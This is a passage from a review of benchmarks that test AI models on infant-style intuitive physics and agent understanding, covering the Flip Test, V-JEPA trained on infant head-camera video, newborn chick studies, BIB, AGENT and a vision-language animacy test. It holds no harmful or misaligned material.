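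PWM-WROP seemed to do better on permanence than on solidity. It ranked between first and third on the three kinds of permanence scene, but only fifth on barriers and eighth on collisions. Each model had only about 5 to 14 comparisons for each kind of scene, so only the broad pattern deserves attention. That pattern matches the original V-JEPA's results on GRASP, where the model showed some understanding of permanence and none of solidity.

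### The Flip Test

A generated video can look natural and still be wrong for the scene it started from. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks for this with pairs of starting pictures that are almost identical but lead to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box overhangs the edge of a table by slightly less than half its length in the first picture, so it should stay up, and by slightly more in the second, so it should fall. If a generator makes the box stay up in both videos, the second is wrong, even if both look natural.

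The main test has 300 pairs, half of them simulated and half made from photographs or realistic stills. Besides boxes on edges, they include balls that may or may not fit through a gap and seesaws that tip one way or the other. Two vision-language models watch each generated video and report which outcome it shows, and the video counts as correct only if both report the right one. Zhang and colleagues refused to use vision-language models as judges because of their poor record on core knowledge. That objection is weaker here because the judges only have to report whether a box fell, not whether it should have.

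None of the 11 generators did well when the researchers tested them in November 2026. The best, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, got both videos right for 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. No other model did better on the simulated pairs. Random choice between the two outcomes would give 25%, but the generators usually produced the same outcome twice, which guarantees a failure. They did this in 89% of the simulated pairs and 72% of the realistic ones whose videos were clear. Newer and larger models, and those trained specifically for physics or robotics, did little better than the rest.

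A model could score well on pairs by changing its prediction whenever the picture changes, so a second test uses four equally spaced positions. A box might overhang by 38%, 46%, 54% and 62%, so only the middle step takes it past the tipping point. A model that bases its prediction on the overhang should change the outcome only at that step. All 11 generators changed it about as often at the other steps as at the middle one.

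These differences are often tiny, and missing one would not be a serious failure of intuitive physics. Infants who expect a half-supported box to stay up would probably miss a difference of a few millimetres too. But a third test shows that difficulty with fine measurement can't fully explain the models' errors. The researchers tested three of the generators, moving objects in 30 steps from clearly safe to clearly unsafe positions. The share of videos in which the object fell, slid or tipped hardly changed between safe and unsafe positions, even at the extremes. For each kind of scene, the generators tended to produce one particular outcome wherever the object was.

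The pictures contained enough information to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model from late 2026, answered in words from the same starting pictures and did far better than any generator. It did even better when it could write code to measure the pictures before answering. In another condition, the researchers specified in the text prompt which outcome the generators should show.

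| November 2026 | Realistic pairs | Simulated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, not told the outcome | 31.3% | 5.3% |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, told the outcome | 86.7% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, answering in words | 87.3% | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring with code | 93.3% | not tested |

Argon's score is the best evidence here that newer vision-language models can apply a physical rule to what they see, instead of only reciting it. A model that ignored the picture would give the same answer to both halves of a pair and score zero. But each question uses one still picture, so the result doesn't show that Argon can follow a hidden object or a changing quantity through a video, which is where the ConservationBench models failed. Argon was weakest near the tipping point. In the 30-step test, it was right only 38% of the time at the two closest positions, because it predicted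 a fall too early. With code to measure the overhang, it was right more than 99% of the time across all the steps.

A video generator may predict an outcome correctly but be unable to draw it. Telling the generator the outcome helps separate these two abilities. When Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 was told what would happen, its average score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. Only one judge scored these videos, which slightly inflates the gain, but the gain is much too large for that to explain. Drawing accounts for some of the failures, since the model still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong when told the outcome. Most of the failures occurred because the model didn't work out what the box would do from its position.

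The Flip Test did not examine the generators' internal states, so a probe might still find the overhang there. That would matter to a researcher trying to repair the model, but it would not help someone using the generator to plan a robot's movements, because the video would still show the box staying on the table.

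## Models trained on what infants see

V-JEPA 2 learned from about 1.73 million hours of video. At ten waking hours a day, a person would need over 470 years to watch it all. By two and a half months, after fewer than 800 waking hours, infants react when an object seems to roll through an obstacle. Even if V-JEPA 2 had passed every test, that would not show that an infant could learn about objects from experience, because no infant has that much experience.

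Nativists, who think some knowledge of objects is innate, often argue that a newborn's visual experience is too sparse and noisy to teach it. Empiricists, who think infants learn it, reply that this experience is highly structured in space and time. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out that both sides have relied on intuitions about what such experience can teach. They propose testing this by giving networks the same visual experience as a newborn animal.

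If a network with no built-in concept of objects learns to represent them from infant-like video, the video must contain enough information for that kind of learner. This would undercut the nativist argument that infants see too little to learn the concept from experience, though infants might still be born with it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the video may lack something that infants get, the network may be a poorer learner than an infant, or the test may miss what the network learned.

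### Video from children's heads

Most of the training data for this research comes from two collections of head-camera video. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes the older one, for which three children wore a camera for about two hours a week from the age of six to eight months until they were two or two and a half. All three were only children at the time, and their mothers were psychologists. Published totals range from 415 to over 500 hours, depending on the version. A child has been awake for roughly 9,000 hours by two and a half, so the recordings cover 1–2% of each child's experience.

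The newer collection, *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024), has 868 hours of sharper video from 31 families, with children aged five months to three years. The camera sits on a safety helmet and has a tall field of view, so it can capture an adult's face and a toy in the child's hands at the same time. Its sensors also record how the child's head moves. Parents decided when to record, and most families had a parent with a graduate degree.

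Neither collection covers the first months of life. By five months, when the earliest BabyView recordings begin, infants already look longer when a screen appears to swing through a hidden box. The videos show the view of a child who can pick things up and, later, walk around them. A network may learn more about objects from that view than from a two-month-old's, so its success would be weaker evidence about the youngest infants than it would seem from the hours of video alone.

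Image models have learned less from this video than from curated photographs. Long and colleagues trained DINOv2 on frames from both collections, then used a linear probe to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It got 53% right, compared with 78% when the model was trained on the photograph collection itself. Doubling the BabyView video made no difference to this score. Extrapolating from smaller amounts, the researchers estimated that the model would need more than 10 million hours to match people. However, video from adults' head cameras produced a score of only 54%, so the child's point of view is probably not the main problem. Toddlers can't name all 1,000 categories either, so the test covers more than infants learn.

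### V-JEPA trained on SAYCam

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA learns physics better from infant-like video than from internet video. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of SAYCam and compared it with three other models on IntPhys 2, the realistic test in which every violation happens out of view.

| Model | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
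|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Instructional videos, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mixed video, 1.73 million hours | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored this low even though the researchers used whichever context length worked best. They conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough for current models to learn intuitive physics. They suggest adding information about the child's own movements and actions, because children may learn by relating what they do to what they then see.

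The results do not show that SAYCam is a poor source of object knowledge, because IntPhys 2 may be too hard to detect what a model learned from it. The model trained on 128 hours of instructional video scored over 70% on every principle in the original IntPhys but only 54% on IntPhys 2. A model trained on SAYCam could have learned something similar and still scored low on IntPhys 2. The original IntPhys would have been a better test of the data.

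V-JEPA's short memory is at least as likely as the training data to explain the low scores. Su and colleagues acknowledge that SAYCam is far smaller than a child's real experience, so training on a larger collection of the same kind might give better results.

### The zero-shot world model

A different learner did much better with head-camera video, though on different tests. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on the 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of waking life. "Zero-shot" means the network needs no labelled examples for the tasks it is tested on.

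Each training example is a pair of video frames 0.15 to 0.45 seconds apart. The network receives the whole first frame but only a random 10% of the small patches that make up the second, and has to predict the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the patches from the second show how things have moved. To fill in the second frame, the network must learn which parts of a scene move together.

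The researchers then use this knowledge by making small changes to the input. To find the outline of a cup, for example, the method works as follows:

1. The software takes a small patch of the cup and places it slightly to one side in the second frame, as if the cup had moved.
2. The network predicts the rest of that frame. If it has learned that a cup moves as one piece, it moves the whole cup.
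3. The software compares this with the prediction for an unmoved cup and counts everything that shifted as one object.

A similar comparison tracks a point from one frame to the next. The same comparison between the views from two side-by-side cameras shows which of two points is farther away.

The network judged relative depth correctly more than 90% of the time. It picked out objects as well as several systems trained on human-labelled outlines, though slightly worse than the best of them, and was competitive with specialised systems at tracking motion. On most tasks, a version trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well, as did another that went through that child's recordings once, roughly in the order they were made. Training on a single ordered pass is a more realistic test than repeated passes through shuffled clips, because an infant also gets its experience in order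 and only once.

The physics test shows a hand moving one or two objects, such as pulling away the thing that another object rests on. The network receives the first frame and the hand's new position, and must predict what happens to the objects. After training on BabyView, it was almost always right in nearly all of the five categories, which cover cohesion, two kinds of support, and whether a push carries over to a second object. The released V-JEPA 2 did about as well, but a V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView did not. This difference shows that a failure on infant-like video can come from the learner rather than the video.

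This is still a much easier test than IntPhys 2. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame is, so a roughly correct movement passes. The test also leaves out object permanence, because the network processes only two frames at a time and cannot retain information about an object hidden for several seconds. The study is therefore good evidence that infant-like video contains enough information to learn what moves together, but not that it contains enough to learn that hidden objects persist.

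How much the network learned by itself is also debatable. Aw and colleagues call their approach "architectural nativism", meaning that the network's design, its way of learning and the procedures for extracting answers are innate, while the content comes from experience. They argue that this challenges accounts in which much of the content is innate. But the procedure for outlining a cup treats whatever moves together as one object, which is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion. The researchers supplied that rule, and the network learned which parts of a scene it applies to. When they replaced the procedure with a simpler one that matches similar features, performance fell on every task, so much of the network's success depended on the rule.

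The researchers also measured how quickly each ability developed. They recorded how much of the training it took to reach 80% of the total improvement. The whole run was equivalent to about 95 days of waking life, which gives these approximate times:

| Ability | Share of training | Waking days |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 4.6% | 4 |
| Physics with a hand | 8.7% | 8 |
| Tracking motion | 17.4% | 17 |
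| Outlining objects | 69.8% | 66 |

If infants followed the same course, they would predict what a push does to an object weeks before they could reliably pick out the object. In the core knowledge account, infants can make such predictions only because they can already pick out objects. But the network's abilities may appear in this order because the tests differ in difficulty, since outlining an object exactly is harder than predicting roughly where it will go. Aw and colleagues advise caution for this reason, and say that a proper comparison needs matched tests for children and models. For now, the table is a set of predictions about infants, not evidence that the network develops as they do.

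### Chicks raised with one object

Researchers can't control everything a human infant sees, but they can do this with chicks, which walk on the day they hatch and don't need a parent. Newly hatched chicks also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous moving object they see and trying to stay near it. Researchers can therefore test whether a chick recognises an object by measuring how long the chick stays near it.

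In a 2013 study that Pandey and colleagues describe, Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chick had to choose between this object and an unfamiliar one, shown from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. The chicks recognised their object from the new angles, even when the unfamiliar object's image looked more like what they had seen before.

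Pandey and colleagues then built virtual copies of the chambers and recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around in them. They trained several kinds of network on these images and used a linear probe to test whether each network's internal states distinguished the two objects from new angles. The five types of network in the first experiment scored between 69% and 83%, where guessing gives 50%. The largest training set had 80,000 images, which the researchers estimated was equivalent to about four hours of a chick's visual experience. Networks therefore do not need more data than a newborn animal gets to learn this task.

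Most of these networks were convolutional, so their design already assumed that neighbouring parts of an image belong together. Before training, with random weights, a ten-layer convolutional network scored 60% and a 34-layer one scored 76%. Training raised the best ten-layer network to 89%, so learning contributed a lot too. A four-layer network started close to chance and reached 77% by learning to give similar descriptions to images that came close together in time. Transformers, which have less spatial structure built in, also improved with training.

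Unlike the chicks, the probe learned from labelled images of both objects. In a version without labels, the researchers trained networks only on the familiar object and measured how well they could reconstruct each object. Four of the five networks did better with the familiar one. This supports the view that a general learner can learn to recognise an object by seeing only that object from many positions, but it does not show that the networks learned anything about hidden objects.

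Chicks, too, learn to recognise objects only from some kinds of images. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with solid-looking virtual objects recognised them, but chicks raised with line drawings of the same objects did not. Pandey and colleagues also cite experiments in which chicks failed to recognise objects properly after seeing them move too fast or jerkily. So a network's failure on unnatural images doesn't by itself show that it is a worse learner than an animal.

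### Chicks and hidden objects

*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) also tested chicks, before they could learn object permanence by watching things disappear. The researchers raised eight chicks for four days with one virtual object that nothing ever hid. Two virtual screens then rose, and the object moved behind one and stayed there for two minutes. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen. In a harder version, one screen moved over to cover the object and carried it back to the side, and seven of the eight chicks still chose correctly. This harder version resembles the moving-box test in which V-JEPA 2's predictions failed to keep track of the ball.

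The researchers, who include Spelke, then tried to teach chicks the opposite. For four chicks, an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind the other, thousands of times. When tested, all four still went to the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four other chicks that had seen only normal events. A learner that only picked up the regularities in its experience should have gone to the other screen.

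Wood and colleagues suggest that the expectation forms before hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina of an unhatched chick, and each wave is a bounded patch that moves along a connected path, much as an object does. Neurons that strengthen their connections when they fire close together in time could learn from these waves. Object permanence would then be innate by Spelke's definition, because it works when the chick first sees something hidden, but it might not be innate by Carey's, because the chick would have learned it inside the egg. AI systems could be trained in a similar way, by giving a network artificial waves before any video.

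The blog post *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* proposes a simpler mechanism. The brainstem may keep a running estimate of where something worth approaching is, and shift that estimate along with any movement the chick sees. The chick would then go to the correct screen without representing a hidden object. This would also explain the results of the harder version, because the estimate would move with the screen, and why the chicks didn't learn the opposite rule, because a fixed routine does not learn. Researchers could test this by lowering the screen to reveal an empty floor and measuring whether the chick reacts, since a routine for approaching things need not produce surprise.

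The experiment had only four chicks in each condition, although each chick completed more than a thousand trials on average. Wood and colleagues also note that chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps from place to place develop impaired object permanence, so experience has some effect. The results are strong evidence that a newborn animal can pass a test of object permanence without ever having seen an object go out of sight, but weaker evidence about humans, who develop much more slowly.

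### Watching and acting

Piaget thought that concepts come from action, and the Velcro mitten experiment supports this for concepts of agents. If this is also true of objects, a network can't learn about them from head-camera video alone. The video reflects the child's actions, because the child decides where to go and what to pick up, but a network trained on it gets only the images, with no record of what the child was trying to do.

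The chicks are evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Their chambers contained no solid objects, and they searched for an image on a screen, which they had never touched or moved. At least some animals can therefore pass a test of permanence without handling objects. But the chicks did walk around, which may have helped them. Pandey and colleagues trained networks on the images that such movement produces, without any information about the movement itself, and the networks learned to recognise an object from new angles.

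The body may also explain some of the abilities that nativists attribute to innate knowledge. Samantha Wood (2026) reports experiments in which artificial agents grow up in virtual copies of newborn animals' environments, and argues that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when a general-purpose network controls a suitably structured body. For example, a body that turns towards moving things would give the network much more experience of objects than one that moved at random. What is innate would then be a way of getting useful experience, rather than a concept of an object.

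The case that learning requires action is stronger for solidity than for permanence. A child who presses on a table feels resistance, which a camera doesn't record, and the original V-JEPA showed no sign of having learned solidity from video. Researchers could test part of this idea with BabyView's motion sensors, by training the same network with and without data on the child's head movements. The sensors don't record touch or force, so this test couldn't show whether children have to push against things to learn that they are solid.

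## Tests of whether models understand agents

Goals, unlike objects, do not appear in images. A model can predict movements well by continuing the path it has just seen, without representing what the agent is trying to reach. To test whether a model represents goals, researchers need events in which an agent's earlier movement and its earlier goal lead to different predictions, such as those Woodward created by swapping the two toys.

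### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) turned several infant experiments into silent animations in a single style. The animations show a grid with black barriers from above, with simple coloured shapes representing the agents, objects and tools. The shapes have no eyes or limbs, so an observer must identify the agents mostly by how the shapes behave.

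Each test begins with eight familiarisation videos in which an agent behaves consistently. One of two endings follows. These are the six tasks in the form that infants later saw:

| Task | Eight familiarisation videos | Surprising ending | Matched ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Agent goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | The objects swap places, and it goes to the other object | The objects swap places, and it goes to the same object |
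| New agent | Agent goes to the same one of two objects, in varying places | It goes to the other object | A new agent goes to the other object |
| Blocked goal | As for "new agent" | It goes to the other object, though it could reach either | It goes to the other object because barriers surround the usual one |
| Efficient path | Agent goes round a barrier to an object | The barrier goes or moves, and it still makes the old detour | It takes the shorter path |
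| Inefficient agent | Agent makes the same detours with no barrier in the way | It makes another needless detour | It takes the shorter path |
| Tool | Agent uses a key to remove a barrier, then goes to an object | It goes to the key, though nothing blocks the object | It goes straight to the object |

In the goal and efficient-path tasks, the surprising ending looks more like the familiarisation videos than the matched ending does. An observer that responds only to appearances should therefore get these tasks wrong.

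BIB also supplies 28,000 training episodes, all with expected endings. A classifier can't learn to tell expected endings from surprising ones using this set, because it would need examples of both. A model has to learn what agents normally do and then detect departures from it. The training tasks are simpler than the tests. In one, two objects sit right beside the agent, which always picks the same one. In another, the agent has to find its way to the only object. The goal task requires a model to combine what it learned from both.

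### Old object or old place

Suppose an agent goes to a blue object on the left eight times and ignores a red one on the right. The objects then swap places. An observer who has learned that the agent wants the blue object should expect the agent to go right, while one who has learned that the agent goes left should expect it to go to the red object. Pairwise accuracy distinguishes these observers, because the first will score well above 50% and the second well below. A score near 50% suggests no consistent expectation of either kind.

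Gandhi and colleagues tested three main networks, all inspired by a 2018 design called ToMnet. Each network condenses the familiarisation videos into a list of numbers that describes the agent. Two of the networks use this list to predict the agent's next movement, and the third uses it to predict the next video frame.

One of the movement networks, BC-MLP, processes each moment separately and averages the results. It scored 26% on the goal task, so it predicted that the agent would return to the old place in about three-quarters of the pairs. The other two networks scored about 48% and usually predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of what it had chosen before. All three had learned the training task in which an agent prefers one of two nearby objects, but they did not apply what they had learned when the objects were farther away.

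### Infants and networks on the same videos

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the benchmark's videos to eleven-month-olds over Zoom while caregivers kept their eyes closed. In a first experiment, 26 infants took part in the goal task, the efficient-path task or both. They looked longer at the surprising ending in each task (p = 0.040 and p = 0.016). The main experiment covered all six tasks, with 288 sessions from 58 infants. The researchers then tested the three kinds of network on the same videos, training each kind five times.

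| Task | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Looked longer when the agent went to the other object (p = 0.049) | BC-MLP expected the old place, and the other two had no clear expectation |
| Efficient path | Looked longer at the needless detour (p = 0.008) | All found the detour more surprising |
| Inefficient agent | No clear difference (p = 0.119) | Did not expect the agent to become efficient |
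| New agent | No clear difference (p = 0.071) | No clear difference |
| Blocked goal | No clear difference (p = 0.891) | The video network was more surprised when both objects were within reach |
| Tool | No clear difference (p = 0.853) | More surprised by the needless trip to the key, but only when the barrier was absent |

The infants' result on goals only just reached significance. With six separate tests, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will reach p = 0.05 by chance alone. But the infants in the first experiment showed the same effect, and it agrees with what Woodward found using real hands. The result for efficient paths is stronger.

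Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect a previously inefficient agent to become efficient in a new setting. The evidence for this is weak. The infants did not look reliably longer at the inefficient agent's detour. The researchers rely instead on the finding that this result did not differ significantly from the result for efficient agents, but noisy measurements can also produce such a finding.

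The other null results may have more to do with the videos than with what infants know. In the new-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the matched ending, and infants may have looked at it because it was new. In the blocked-goal task, the barriers changed between familiarisation and test, so infants may have thought the agent was in a different place. The tool task used an unfamiliar key. In earlier studies where infants understood tools, they either already knew the tool, such as a cloth with a toy on it, or had been able to try it.

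The researchers measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' across the six tasks. The distances were 0.297 for the video network, 0.319 for the second movement network and 0.492 for BC-MLP. A hypothetical model that assigned equal surprise to both endings in every task would have been closer than any of them, at 0.143, partly because most of the infants' preferences were small.

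A model with a perfect score on BIB would therefore behave differently from these infants, because it would reliably distinguish endings that they looked at for about the same time. Its score would show that its responses match what psychologists have concluded about infants from many separate experiments. For an engineer, that may be a better target than matching these infants' behavior.

### A model that assumes goals

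The first model to do well on every task had the relevant concepts built in. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) specified how an agent chooses its actions, then used probability theory to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour.

The model, HBToM, assumes that each agent has preferences among objects and a level of efficiency, both of which it must infer. In each video, the agent picks a goal according to its preferences. If barriers surround one object, the model removes that object from the options. The agent then chooses each step with a probability that depends on the total cost of reaching the goal that way:

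probability of a step = exp(−β × cost by that step) ÷ sum of exp(−β × cost) over all possible steps

Here β is the agent's efficiency. Suppose one step leads to a route requiring 5 units of effort and another to a route requiring 7. The agent is about 7.4 times as likely to take the step toward the easier route if β is 1, and moves at random if β is 0. If an agent repeatedly makes needless detours, the model infers a low β and rates further detours as less surprising.

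HBToM learns preferences in a similar way. Suppose it starts as if the agent had already chosen each of two objects once. After eight trips to the blue object, the probability that the agent will choose blue next is (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 90%. Because the model assumes that goals are objects, the blue object's location does not affect this probability, and the model cannot make BC-MLP's mistake of treating a place as the goal.

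HBToM measures how much an ending changes its estimates of the agent's goal and efficiency, and how improbable the movements are overall. It classifies an ending as implausible if any of these measures is unusual. The model scored between 94.9% and 99.7% on the six tasks.

HBToM's success, like ADEPT's on objects, shows that the built-in concepts are enough to solve the tasks, but not that a learner would discover them. HBToM is also given the positions of the shapes instead of having to find them in the video. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) left HBToM out of its comparison because the model makes strong assumptions and its plausibility scores depend on classifiers trained on artificial data similar to the tests. BIB's training set was meant to prevent models from being trained on data that closely resembles the tests.

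### Later neural networks

Two later networks did better than the original three, but on different tasks. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) used a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another. It processes only the three patches of each frame that changed most, which usually include the agent, to save computation. Bortoletto and colleagues' network, IRENE, receives a list of everything in the scene instead of pixels. The list gives each item's type, shape, colour and position, and comes with a description of how the items are arranged. It also identifies the agent, so IRENE doesn't have to recognise one.

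| Task | BC-MLP | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.3% | 80.8% | 48.5% | 99.7% |
| New agent | 48.7% | 49.2% | 74.9% | 99.2% |
| Blocked goal | 76.9% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 99.7% |
| Efficient path | 94.0% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 94.9% |
| Inefficient agent | 73.8% | 34.1% | 85.7% | 96.6% |
| Tool | 67.0% | 84.7% | 71.5% | 98.5% |

For the inefficient-agent row, the models saw a different pair from the one the infants saw. In the models' pair, two agents make the same needless detour, and the model should be more surprised by the agent that was efficient before.

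The transformer scored 80.8% on the goal task, which shows that a network can learn to expect the old object without built-in goals. It did almost as well after one familiarisation video as after eight. However, it could succeed by associating one shape with another, much as critics proposed that infants associate a hand with the toy it touches. Its results on the other tasks give little sign of a broader concept of agency. For example, when a new agent appeared, the transformer drew the old agent in its place about 28% of the time.

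The network also did well on the tool task without understanding the tool. It often predicted that the green barrier would disappear near the end of the video, even when the agent had not used the key. In training, the barrier was always gone by the time the agent reached its goal, so the network seems to have learned when the barrier disappears without learning that the key removes it.

Bortoletto and colleagues interpret IRENE's 74.9% on the new-agent task as evidence that it links preferences to particular agents. One of their control experiments makes this doubtful. When the input described only the relations between neighbouring items, the score on this task rose to 98.2%, but this version scored only 49.8% on the goal task and 31.7% on efficient paths, which means its prediction error was usually lower for the inefficient path. A network that predicts agents' paths this poorly is unlikely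 to track what each agent wants. The new agent may have lowered its prediction error for some other reason.

A shortcut can also raise a model's score. When the researchers removed the training task with keys and barriers, IRENE's average on the tool task rose from 71.5% to 80.4%. In two of the three versions of the tool task, the correct prediction is that the agent goes straight to the object, which is also what a network will predict if it has never learned what a green barrier does.

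### AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tested some of the same ideas in more varied physical settings. Its 8,400 three-dimensional videos show a cone, cube or sphere climbing ramps, jumping over walls and crossing gaps. As in BIB, the training episodes have only expected endings.

AGENT has four scenarios. One is about preferences and another is about efficient paths, as in BIB. In the third, an agent jumps behind a screen for no visible reason, and the screen then drops. A wall behind it would explain the jump, while an empty floor or a wall with a doorway would not. The fourth tests whether an observer can infer preferences from effort. An agent crosses a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but gives up when a similar obstacle blocks a different object. When both objects are available, the agent should choose the one it worked harder for.

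The researchers compared a neural network, ToMnet-G, with a Bayesian model called BIPaCK. Like HBToM, BIPaCK assumes that an agent wants an object and tries to get it cheaply. It rebuilds the scene in a physics engine and looks for the path that maximises:

value of the object reached − total cost of the movements

It measures effort by the force needed to move the agent, so a high wall takes more effort to get over than a low one. Both models received the true positions and sizes of everything in the scene.

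| | Trained on all kinds of trial | Tested on a kind of trial left out of training | Tested on a scenario left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPaCK | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| ToMnet-G | 90% | 65% | 71% |

Individual adults scored 91% on a sample of the trials, so ToMnet-G seems to match them when its training covers everything. But its results varied widely. On preference trials, it was always right when the less preferred object was harder to reach. When both objects were equally easy to reach, it scored only 57% in one version and 67% in the other. It had learned to predict that agents avoid the harder obstacle, which doesn't help when neither object is harder to reach.

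The most revealing failure came from a test in which an agent passed through a wall. When its training did not include this kind of trial, ToMnet-G got only 5% of the pairs right, almost always rating a path through the wall as less surprising than an efficient path that did not go through it. It had apparently learned that agents take short paths, but not that walls limit which paths are possible. Expecting agents to act efficiently is of little use without knowing that objects are solid, which BIPaCK got from its physics engine.

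AGENT has had less influence on later models than BIB. Bortoletto and colleagues reported in 2024 that no other paper had used it, probably because its creators, Shu and colleagues, had not released the code for the models or the evaluation. They tested only adults, so their results show that the videos make sense to adults but not how infants would respond.

### Several agents at once

*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) extends BIB's grid world with eight tasks, most of them involving more than one agent. The researchers tested a transformer that predicts the next video frame from pixels alone. The model scored 73.7% on BIB's goal task but did poorly on most of the new tasks.

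| New task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Self-moving shape pursues the same object | 40.8% |
| Pushed shape does not pursue the same object | 53.5% |
| Agent copies the one it approached earlier | 38.6% |
| Same, but the movement could have another purpose | 50.2% |
| Agent acts on a true belief | 97.5% |
| Agent acts on a false belief | 2.4% |
| Agent approaches one that helped it | 60.7% |
| Agent avoids one that hindered it | 58.3% |

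The top two rows test the distinction between agents and objects. During familiarisation, a shape reaches the same object each time, either starting to move by itself or moving only after a rotating spinner hits it. The objects then swap places, and a grey square hides how the shape's final movement begins. If the shape is an agent, it should go to its usual object, but there is no reason to expect this of a shape that only moves when pushed. The model did not make this distinction, even though it usually expected agents to keep their goals in the original BIB task.

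In both belief tasks, someone moves an object from one room to another while the agent that wants it either watches or is away. The model expected the agent to go to the object's real location in nearly every case, which is correct only when the agent saw the move. Its 97.5% score on the true-belief task is therefore no evidence that it represents true beliefs, because a model that does not represent beliefs at all would get the same score.

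The scores for helping and hindering are slightly above chance, and some of the errors may come from how the model draws the scene rather than from misunderstanding it. In one example, the model correctly showed an agent approaching a bystander instead of the hinderer, but put the agent on the wrong side of the bystander. In training, agents in such scenes had always started near the top of the grid.

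Li and colleagues did not report testing infants on these tasks, and some of the expected answers rest on infant findings that have not held up well. These include infants' preference for helpers, which they cite as background for the helping task, and infants' sensitivity to false beliefs, which they cite for the belief task. A low score on either task is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks something infants have. The test of self-moving and pushed shapes has a better basis in infant research, so the model's failure there is more informative.

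### Animacy in vision-language models

Researchers seem to have tested recent general-purpose models on agents much less often than on objects. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) reports one test that includes models from 2026. Treger and Ullman first tested whether a network learns to predict behaviour faster if it already has the concept of an animate thing. Their training scenes used icons of people, animals and everyday objects. Animate actors followed an object when it moved, while inanimate ones returned to the same place.

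With 320 training examples, a network that received the label "animate" or "inanimate" for each actor soon made perfect predictions, while a similar network without the labels reached about 80%. In a longer version of the task with entirely new actors, the network with labels scored 100% and the one without scored 65%. The size of this advantage is unsurprising, because the label determines which of the two rules applies. In another experiment, a network that first learned to classify actors by whether they moved by themselves, and then used this classification to make predictions, also did better than a network that had to learn everything at once. But the researchers had chosen the concept and trained the network to recognise it, so the result shows that animacy is useful to a learner but doesn't show that a learner will discover it without help.

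Treger and Ullman then tested 200 adults and eight vision-language models on a version of Woodward's experiment. In half the videos, an animate actor, such as a girl or a dog, moved to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum pushed something inanimate, such as a ball, towards one of the objects. The objects then swapped places, and the viewer chose which of two pictures was more likely to come next. Treger and Ullman counted it as correct to expect animate actors to go to the same object as before and inanimate ones to go to the same place.

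Accuracy alone hides whether a model treated the two kinds of actor differently. The published scores also give the share of videos for which people and models chose the old place:

| | Animate actor | Inanimate actor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 25% | 81% | 56 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 15% | 88% | 73 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 90% | 53 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 58% | 42 points |
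| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 94% | 31 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 50% | 3 points |
| Qwen VL Max | 52% | 49% | −3 points |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 60% | −5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 59% | 47% | −12 points |

Treger and Ullman emphasise that the models could nearly always tell whether an actor was animate, but that most did not use this to predict what it would do. That describes the bottom four models well, but the top four did treat animate and inanimate actors differently. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which was right about only 37% of the animate actors, chose the old place much less often for them than for inanimate ones. Its main problem was that it tended to expect the old place for both kinds of actor. Developers have since replaced all eight models, and the trend within each family suggests that newer ones would do at least as well.

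A large difference is only limited evidence for a concept of agency. The pendulum appeared only in the inanimate videos, so a model could have responded to the pendulum instead of the actor. A model may also know from text that girls and dogs go after things they want. A better test would use unfamiliar shapes that either start moving by themselves or move only when something hits them, as Li and colleagues did. Five-month-olds could use this cue when Luo and Baillargeon showed them a self-moving box.

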